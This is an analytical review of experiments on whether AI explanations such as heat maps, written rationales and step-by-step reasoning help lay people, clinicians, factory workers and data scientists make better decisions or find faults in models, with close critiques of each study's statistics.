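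Even rationales with good ratings could be harmful. When the AI was wrong, people with well-rated rationales lost 12 points more than people with well-rated heat maps (p = 0.033). Asking experts to rate the explanations would have been a much cheaper test, but it would have missed this danger.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma. Its rationale was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Such asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma but also occurs in harmless moles. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They suggest that naming a feature leads people to see it in an ambiguous photograph, whereas people shown a heat map have to work out what the highlighted area means. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

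### How accurate the AI has to be

The written rationale had the highest average because the AI was right so often. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the rationale changes lay accuracy by 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points, and the bare prediction changes it by 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%, and the bare prediction does better if the AI is right less often than that.

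When the AI is right 58% of the time, however, both displays make people about 1.3 percentage points less accurate than they are alone. The rationale starts to help when the AI is right about 61% of the time, and the bare prediction at about 63%. Judged on average accuracy alone, the bare prediction is therefore never the best choice for these lay people. When the AI is not accurate enough for the rationale to help, they do better without seeing any AI output.

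The calculation assumes that each display's effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but people may learn how far to rely on an AI. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an earlier experiment. Doctors diagnosed photographs, saw an AI's suggestion and then learned the right answer. They worked with one of two versions of an AI, which were right 47% and 84% of the time. On photographs for which both versions made the same suggestion, primary care physicians changed their diagnoses 54% of the time with the weaker AI and 61% with the stronger one. Such feedback would reduce the losses from a poor AI, but someone checking a mole at home rarely gets it.

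The 58% is also a rough estimate. The preprint's adjusted figures, which account for age, experience and other characteristics, give about 55%, and the underlying effects are uncertain enough that the true value could be well above or below either figure.

As in fraud review, some mistakes do more harm than others. At 83% AI accuracy, the bare prediction becomes the better choice if a mistake the AI causes is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as one it prevents. That could easily be true if the AI's mistakes include telling people that a melanoma is harmless. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 11 points on photographs of moles but by only half a point on photographs of melanomas (p = 0.55), so nearly all the benefit was fewer false alarms. To choose a display for the public, designers would need to know how many melanomas people miss with each one.

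An average can hide differences between patients too. The weaker AI in the experiment by Groh and colleagues was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but when primary care physicians used it, the gap in their own accuracy between the two widened by five points. Testing the AI by itself would not have revealed this. With the more accurate AI that Xu and colleagues used, the physicians' gap narrowed from 4.6 points to 2.9, but that change could be due to chance.

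### Doctors gained least from the rationale

Without the AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and had it among their three suggestions 16.1% of the time. Diagnosing from a single photograph is hard because doctors normally examine the skin and ask about symptoms. Even dermatologists put the right diagnosis first only 27% of the time in the experiment by Groh and colleagues. The AI helped the physicians greatly with every display. The next table shows the gains in percentage points.

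| What physicians saw | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published study, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true in the first column, but they did best with the heat map in the second, which is the relevant column when a doctor is deciding what to investigate. The eight-point gap in the first column between the prediction alone and the rationale could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from the rationale being 21 points worse to four points better. The study therefore offers no good evidence that explanations improved the physicians' diagnoses, and only weak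 evidence that they made them worse.

The rationale may also have helped the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the rationale (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08), a significant difference (p = 0.018). A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, which may be more useful than a few extra correct guesses from a photograph.

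Specialists may also benefit more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists, whose accuracy was 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations (p = 0.013). But 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations.

The physicians' results also depend on the AI's accuracy. Xu and colleagues selected photographs on which the AI was right about 79% of the time, but in testing, its average accuracy on the four main conditions was only 48%. At 48% accuracy, the 26-point benefit of showing the prediction alone would fall to about 16 points, if physicians gained as much from each correct diagnosis as they did in the study.

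### Whether expertise protects against the AI's mistakes

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. It may have, but comparing their losses with those of lay people is misleading, because the physicians had far fewer correct answers to lose. Without help, they were right 11.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for lay people.

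A doctor can also follow a wrong AI suggestion without any change in accuracy, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. Groh and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, primary care physicians gave up a correct leading diagnosis in fewer than 2% of cases, but when all their own diagnoses were wrong as well, they put the AI's wrong suggestion first 14% of the time. Some of these swaps between wrong diagnoses could still matter to a patient, because one may lead to a more harmful treatment than another.

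The physicians also resisted the AI when it was right. With its help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. Their apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore partly be reluctance to take any advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which discusses this study among others, concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

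Lay people and physicians did different tasks, with different AI models and rationales written for different readers. Only the medical students can be compared directly with the physicians, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues labelled participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also about seven percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

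The label "deferential" doesn't distinguish deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly. If the AI is wrong about two of them, she has a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both wrong too, and she could count as deferential without having taken any advice. More skilled participants are less likely to receive the label, whether or not they think more independently.

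The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Without help, deferential lay people scored 65.8% and the rest scored 72.5%. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but their definition of deference would produce some of the difference anyway. A better measure would be how often people change a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one.

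The comparison with students still supports the modest conclusion that doctors with more knowledge are more likely to reach the right answer when the AI is wrong. Columbia DBMI goes further, stating that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint's figures are less regular. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with five to ten years, or more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group.

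### Who should answer first

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Final accuracy does not support this, because it was almost the same whether people first answered before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Lay people who answered before seeing it were half a point more accurate (p = 0.65), and physicians who did so were two points less accurate (p = 0.57). The comparison also did not isolate the effect of order, because the AI's output was visible for the final answer in one order and hidden in the other.

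The preprint's recommendation to let the human go first rests mainly on the share of deferential participants. When the AI went first, that share was about eight percentage points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read rationales. Neither increase was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, and both depend on the same flawed label. The results are only suggestive, although the preprint calls them "clear evidence."

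People who answer before seeing the AI's assessment may still be unduly influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants moved on average about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer. The effect was stronger under time pressure. The skin experiment had no comparable pressure, so a busy doctor might be easier to sway than its participants were.

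*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, found some advantages in having physicians consult an AI before answering rather than after. The trial gave 70 American physicians written cases based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but those who consulted the AI first scored nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

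The AI alone scored close to 90%, which may explain why seeing its answer early did no harm. When the AI is much better than the doctor, being influenced by it usually helps. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that when physicians entered their own answers first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis drew on those answers, which may have made it less useful as a second opinion.

The order of buttons can also affect doctors' diagnoses. After showing the AI's suggestion, Groh and colleagues gave doctors three buttons: make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list, or ignore it. When the "leading diagnosis" button moved from the top to the bottom, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. The share of cases in which they put the right diagnosis first fell by seven percentage points for primary care physicians and 12 for dermatologists. These effects are about as large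 as the gap between the best and worst displays for the physicians in the later study, so experiments that compare explanations need to keep the rest of the screen the same.

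## Factory inspection, X-ray reading and hospital diagnosis

Explanations gave fraud analysts and primary care physicians no clear benefit beyond that of the model's output alone, but they have helped some other experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which adding a heat map to an AI's score made factory workers and radiologists significantly more accurate.

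### Heat maps that made experts more accurate

The factory workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards at a Siemens plant in Switzerland, looking for missing, wrong or faulty components. The researchers set a limit of 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, to match the workers' normal conditions. All 48 workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that highlighted where the board looked abnormal.

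In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either an AI's score alone or the score and a heat map. Only 14% of the images in each experiment showed a defect or lesion, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed. Someone who passed everything would score 50%.

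| | Boards: score | Boards: score and heat map | Boards: AI by itself | X-rays: score | X-rays: score and heat map | X-rays: AI by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

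The heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists. The paper's standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 12 points and 1 to 8 points, respectively. Neither group took longer with the heat maps. The factory workers' median error rate fell fivefold, the result highlighted in the abstract, but their average error rate fell about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%.

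Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to persuade people to follow the AI when it was right and help them overrule it when it was wrong. In the factory, the heat maps did both, but nearly all of the improvement came from workers following correct advice. The AI's own results imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards. A typical worker made about 13 mistakes with the score alone and three with the heat map. Of the ten or so mistakes avoided, only about half of one is explained by workers catching the AI's errors.

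The AI was also wrong about five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists with heat maps followed its right predictions about ten percentage points more often than the other radiologists did, and its wrong predictions about seven points more often. This looks more like greater deference to the AI in general than better judgement, although five images are too few to be sure. The heat maps still led to about four fewer false alarms per 50 X-rays, which could spare healthy patients a further scan, and the radiologists found just as many lesions. Copying the AI would have produced even fewer false alarms but missed two of the seven lesions.

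Telling workers that the AI was right about 39 boards in 40 might have produced some of the same benefit. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, largely because they overruled it too often. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and they might have overruled it less if they had known. A third group that saw the score and the accuracy figure, but no heat map, would have shown how much of the improvement depended on an explanation.

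### When the advice changes along with the explanation

A later experiment with radiologists seems to support explanations even more strongly. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4. The researchers had asked it for a diagnosis for one group, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments for another, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning for the third.

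| Advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

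Asking a language model to reason step by step can also change its answer. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it, so both the format and the quality of the advice changed. Each case counts for five points of a radiologist's score. If, for example, correct advice on the extra case raised a radiologist's chance of diagnosing it from 20% to 90%, that alone would add 3.5 points to the group's average, or about half of the lead.

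The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the plain-diagnosis group (p = 0.016). They also repeated the comparison using only cases in which the advice was equally correct in every format. The published percentages suggest that eight of the 20 cases remained. On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list of five, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice was likely to make the most difference. The high scores also suggest that GPT-4 was right about nearly all of the eight, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well radiologists catch its mistakes.

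Other figures in the paper bear on mistakes directly. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. With a plain diagnosis they did so 25% of the time if the few words of accompanying explanation were sound and 31% if they were flawed. There is no sign here that the reasoning helped anyone notice an error. The list of five did worst, because radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, even though the list contained alternatives. (The formats were wrong about partly different cases, so these comparisons are rough.)

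The control, a plain diagnosis, sometimes included brief reasons. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. The experiment therefore compared a longer explanation with a shorter or missing one.

Researchers can avoid the main problem by settling the diagnosis first and then presenting it in different ways, as in the skin experiments. However, the rationale then can't show how the AI reached its answer.

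In the earlier study of low blood oxygen during surgery, the effect of the explanation cannot be separated from the effect of the prediction. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; final version 2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who rated each patient's risk. They divided the cases into two sets and gave each anaesthetist the AI's predictions with explanations for one set and no help with the other.

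Each score measures how well the risk ratings separated patients whose oxygen fell from those whose oxygen did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When judging risk before an operation, the anaesthetists scored 0.60 alone and 0.76 with the AI's predictions and explanations, while the AI by itself scored 0.83. For risk over the next five minutes of surgery, the anaesthetists scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI's help, while the AI by itself scored 0.81.

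The average anaesthetist who saw both the AI's estimate and its explanations would have done better by copying the estimate. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists moved away from the AI's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The results do not rule out that the explanations made the anaesthetists less accurate than they would have been with the estimate alone.

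The explanations may have had a use that the experiment did not measure. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's risk is 2.4 times the normal level. The explanation divides this into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for high body mass, 1.4 for shallow breaths, 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. An anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but can adjust the ventilator. To test whether explanations help with that decision, researchers would need to record what anaesthetists do about a warning, and whether it is the right thing to do. (Such a list describes the model's calculation, so deeper breaths would not necessarily reduce the risk by the amount shown.)

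### Heat maps of a biased model

Regulators have a different hope, that doctors will use explanations to notice when a model's output is based on bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

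Each participant was to diagnose two patients without AI, three with a standard AI model, and three with a model whose prediction for one of the diseases the researchers had deliberately biased. The trial's registration record, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the biases. One model always rated heart failure as very likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, another always rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over, and the third always rated COPD as very likely if the X-ray had passed through a particular image filter. About half of the participants saw heat maps with the predictions.

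| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Participants' accuracy with the biased models was only 2.3 points higher when they saw the heat maps, and the difference was not significant, although the maps should have revealed the bias. The pneumonia model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A co-author told Axios, for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), that the heart failure model highlighted body fat.

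Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. That is the best single interpretation, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. At the upper end, heat maps would have undone nearly two-thirds of the harm. The experiment does rule out a full recovery, so a hospital cannot buy a biased model and rely on heat maps to make it safe.

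### Which comparisons each experiment made

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate from ultrasound images how far pregnancies had progressed. The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate, and 14.3 days when the clinicians also saw an explanation that compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant (p = 0.6). Practice could have produced some of it, because all the clinicians went through the three stages in that order. But the statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real change harder to detect.

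In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. They saw the AI's finding alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers randomised the order of the four formats and told participants that each came from a different AI, so that their opinion of one format would not affect the next. All four used the same image classifier.

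| Experiment | No AI | AI output alone | Output with explanation | Placebo explanation | Where the AI's mistakes came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Its own: 5 of 200 boards, 5 of 50 X-rays |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes | Roughly | Yes | No | Its own: 4 to 7 of 20 cases |
| Lundberg and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Its own |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Planted bias in 3 of 6 cases |
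| Nicolson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Its own: 9.4 days' average error |
| Kayser and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Chosen so that 30% of findings were wrong |

A group without AI is useful even when a study measures how much the explanation adds to the score. Senoner and colleagues had no such group, so nobody knows how well the factory workers would have done unaided. An unexplained score might have distracted them and made them worse, in which case the heat map's benefit would partly have offset that harm. This possibility matters to a factory deciding whether to install the system, but not to one that already uses the score.

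None of the six experiments included a placebo explanation. One would have been especially useful in the experiments on low blood oxygen, pregnancy dating and radiology cases, where the AI alone outperformed the assisted experts. As with skin diagnosis, anything that makes people defer to a more accurate AI tends to raise their accuracy. A meaningless heat map might have produced part of the same improvement in the radiologists' lesion detection, since they deferred more whether the AI was right or wrong. A placebo effect is a less likely explanation for the factory result, because random highlighting would have directed workers to defect-free parts of the board and would not have helped them overrule the AI.

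Medical studies can also use placebo explanations, like the random ones shown to fraud analysts. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test with ten cases. Doctors chose an insulin dose unaided, then saw the AI's dose, then saw the dose with an explanation that they did not know was faulty. The researchers had shuffled the patient's features and their supposed contributions, and experts had checked that none of the results happened to describe a rare but plausible case. This check is worth copying, because a random explanation that happens to make medical sense is no longer a placebo.

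Careful designs are still uncommon. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rated only eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounted for about five of the six points gained, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

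### Whether the user can check the explanation

Workers could check the heat maps of circuit boards in seconds. They could compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on the picture of the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. They could often also see when the AI had reacted to dust or unusual lighting. These checks take little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people from an online marketplace, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they had for the factory workers.

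Clinicians had to infer more from the hospital heat maps. A clinician who sees highlighted bones in a supposed case of pneumonia has to realise that the model is responding to the patient's age and that its prediction deserves little weight. She still does not know whether the patient has pneumonia, because an AI can be right for a bad reason, so she has to start the diagnosis again from the other evidence. She may be tempted to assume instead that the heat map is merely imprecise. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The heat map may not have helped at all with the COPD model, because a filter that alters a whole image has no particular location to highlight.

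Another reason the ultrasound explanations were hard to check is that clinicians usually date a pregnancy by taking measurements, and the participants in the study by Nicolson and colleagues had no training in estimating gestational age by eye. An explanation that part of a scan resembles a 30-week foetus is useful only to someone who can judge the resemblance. The effect of the explanations also varied widely between participants. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit.

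A wrong answer can come with an explanation that contains no errors, so being able to check the explanation is not enough. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. The finding and the explanation can each be correct or incorrect, which gives four combinations.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
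|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convinces the doctor of a right answer | Makes the doctor doubt a right answer |
| AI wrong | Misleads the doctor into agreeing | Reveals the mistake |

Explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the answer and did harm otherwise. For example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs for one X-ray, but its explanations were good enough that doctors agreed. Written explanations caused significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall. The heat map might have helped by showing doctors where to look for the features mentioned in the text, but the experiment did not establish why the combination worked.

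This suggests that a developer should check whether explanations get visibly worse when the model is wrong. If they don't, reading them carefully won't help users catch mistakes. But even if they always do, that may not be enough. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with a flawed explanation, and radiologists still followed those diagnoses about as often as they followed wrong ones with little or no reasoning.

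### How the researchers chose the AI's mistakes

If the AI in an experiment is always right, any explanation that makes people agree with it will score well. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians saw only correct advice, to keep the study short, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

Using a model's natural mistakes is more realistic, but an accurate model makes so few that researchers learn little about them. The factory experiment collected 9,600 judgements, but its evidence about overruling the AI comes from only five boards. Kayser and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting cases so that 30% of the AI's findings were wrong and explanations of every quality were well represented. This makes it easier to compare combinations of AI correctness and explanation quality, but the average result describes an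 artificial mix of cases, and a hospital would have to reweight it to match its own model.

Researchers can choose how many mistakes to plant and how serious to make them. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model made the predictions in half of the AI-assisted cases, and its biased predictions were always confident. Very few hospitals would keep using such a system. Based on the trial's averages, predictions without heat maps would do more good than harm if the bias affected fewer than about one patient in five. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three. Both thresholds have wide margins of error.

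Seeing an obviously bad model can also change how people treat a good one. Senoner and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment, apparently this one, in which heat maps added only 1.5 points to accuracy. They suggest that seeing biased explanations reduced participants' trust in the AI, which made the sound explanations less useful. This could explain some of the difference between the two studies. Researchers could test it by showing some participants only the standard model.

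Planted mistakes are most dangerous when they sound reasonable. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Most physicians in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect them, although without an untrained group the trial can't show how much it helped.

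### Trust as the measure of success

Some studies of experts measure trust instead of the quality of decisions, and they can find very large effects. In a randomised trial of AI treatment recommendations for cancer that appeared in May 2026, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust. The trial compared traditional explanations with atomic fact-checking, which splits a recommendation into separate claims and links each one to a passage in a treatment guideline. For example, a recommendation for a prostate cancer patient might be split into separate claims about the stage of the tumour, the drug and how long to take it.

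Atomic fact-checking raised trust by 0.94 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of ratings with traditional explanations. For comparison, the heat maps in the hospital trial changed accuracy by about two points.

The format has an advantage because a clinician can open the guideline and check whether it supports the claim. It provides evidence for the recommendation more than an account of how the model reached it, which may be more useful to someone choosing a treatment. But trust was a poor predictor of good decisions in the meal experiments, and links to respectable sources might also increase trust in a recommendation that cites a sound guideline that doesn't apply to the patient.

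More trust is an improvement only if people started with too little, as the clinicians dating pregnancies did. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician used the AI's estimate when it was better than their own, or ignored it when it was worse. With explanations, 69% of estimates met this standard, and clinicians failed to use a better estimate more than twice as often as they used a worse one. Greater trust would probably have helped them, but the explanations did not increase it. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could be due to chance, while the clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

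For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units. The interviewees valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations and when deciding whether to trust a new tool. They expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with the tool. The researchers showed them correct warnings about deteriorating patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's factors matched that sign. The disagreement did not worry the interviewees much, as long as the warnings were accurate.

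That attitude is sensible for a nurse who only needs to know which patient to visit, but it also suggests she would not use the explanation to detect a false alarm. If clinicians stop reading explanations once a tool has proved reliable, an experiment that introduces them to a new AI will overstate how much the explanations affect their daily work.

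## Finding faults in a model

Finding faults is the main task for developers and auditors, whereas for the clinicians who worked with biased models, noticing the bias was secondary to diagnosing patients. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 researchers and practitioners had used explanations to debug a model.

Natural faults are hard to study because nobody knows how many a model has, so researchers usually train a model to have a particular fault. They confirm that the fault is present, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Some investigators get an explanation tool and others work without it. The researchers then count how often each group names the right fault, how often it reports a fault in a sound model, and how long the search takes.

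False alarms matter because anything that makes people more suspicious will lead them to find more real faults, even if it gives them no useful information. Suppose investigators find a planted fault in a fraud model 70% of the time with a tool and 40% without it. Suppose they also report a fault in 30% of sound models with the tool and 10% without it. If one model in ten is faulty, then for every 100 models the tool raises the number of real faults found from four to seven, and the number of false alarms from nine to 27. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a false alarm takes to check and how much damage a missed fault would do.

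### Data scientists who explained faults away

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so it is simple enough to read directly.

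The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. They then asked participants about each affected input and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, only four people questioned the spike. Three noticed that two inputs both recorded education, three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44.

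Participants did better on two problems that they could identify with little help from the charts. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

Some people used the charts to explain away their suspicions. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

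Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped. People with only the data might have found more or fewer of the faults. A count of ages, for example, would have revealed the surplus of 38-year-olds.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. These participants were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. Participants who read the charts more accurately tended to give lower deployment ratings, which suggests that training might help, although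 the researchers had not planned that analysis.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

The questions in the census study directed people to the affected inputs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when a developer does not know where to look. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. For the faulty versions, they added a false cue, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class.

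They then checked whether each model had the fault by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model faulty only if this changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and sound only if it did so less than 10% of the time. Without this check, an explanation that left out the cue might have been correct, because the model might not have used the cue.

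The researchers compared heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When a faulty bone-age model was given an image with the tag, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. When the cue was the blurred background, they scored between 0.13 and 0.21, so even a developer who suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming it from the heat maps.

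Heat maps of models that did not rely on the tag also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged images. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame a model that was working properly. Guided backpropagation, the technique that failed the test with random weights, had the highest scores for both the real fault and the false alarm.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed model. They warned some participants about possible false cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

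| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. But even without a warning, people rated the faulty model one point lower with heat maps or concept scores than with predictions alone, and rated the sound model no lower. The effect is modest and too small to stop a release. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, which looks like general suspicion.

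These medians are rough. People who were warned and saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one, which makes little sense. Recommendations are also an indirect measure, because someone can distrust a model for a reason unrelated to the cue. Counting how many people named the cue would be a better test.

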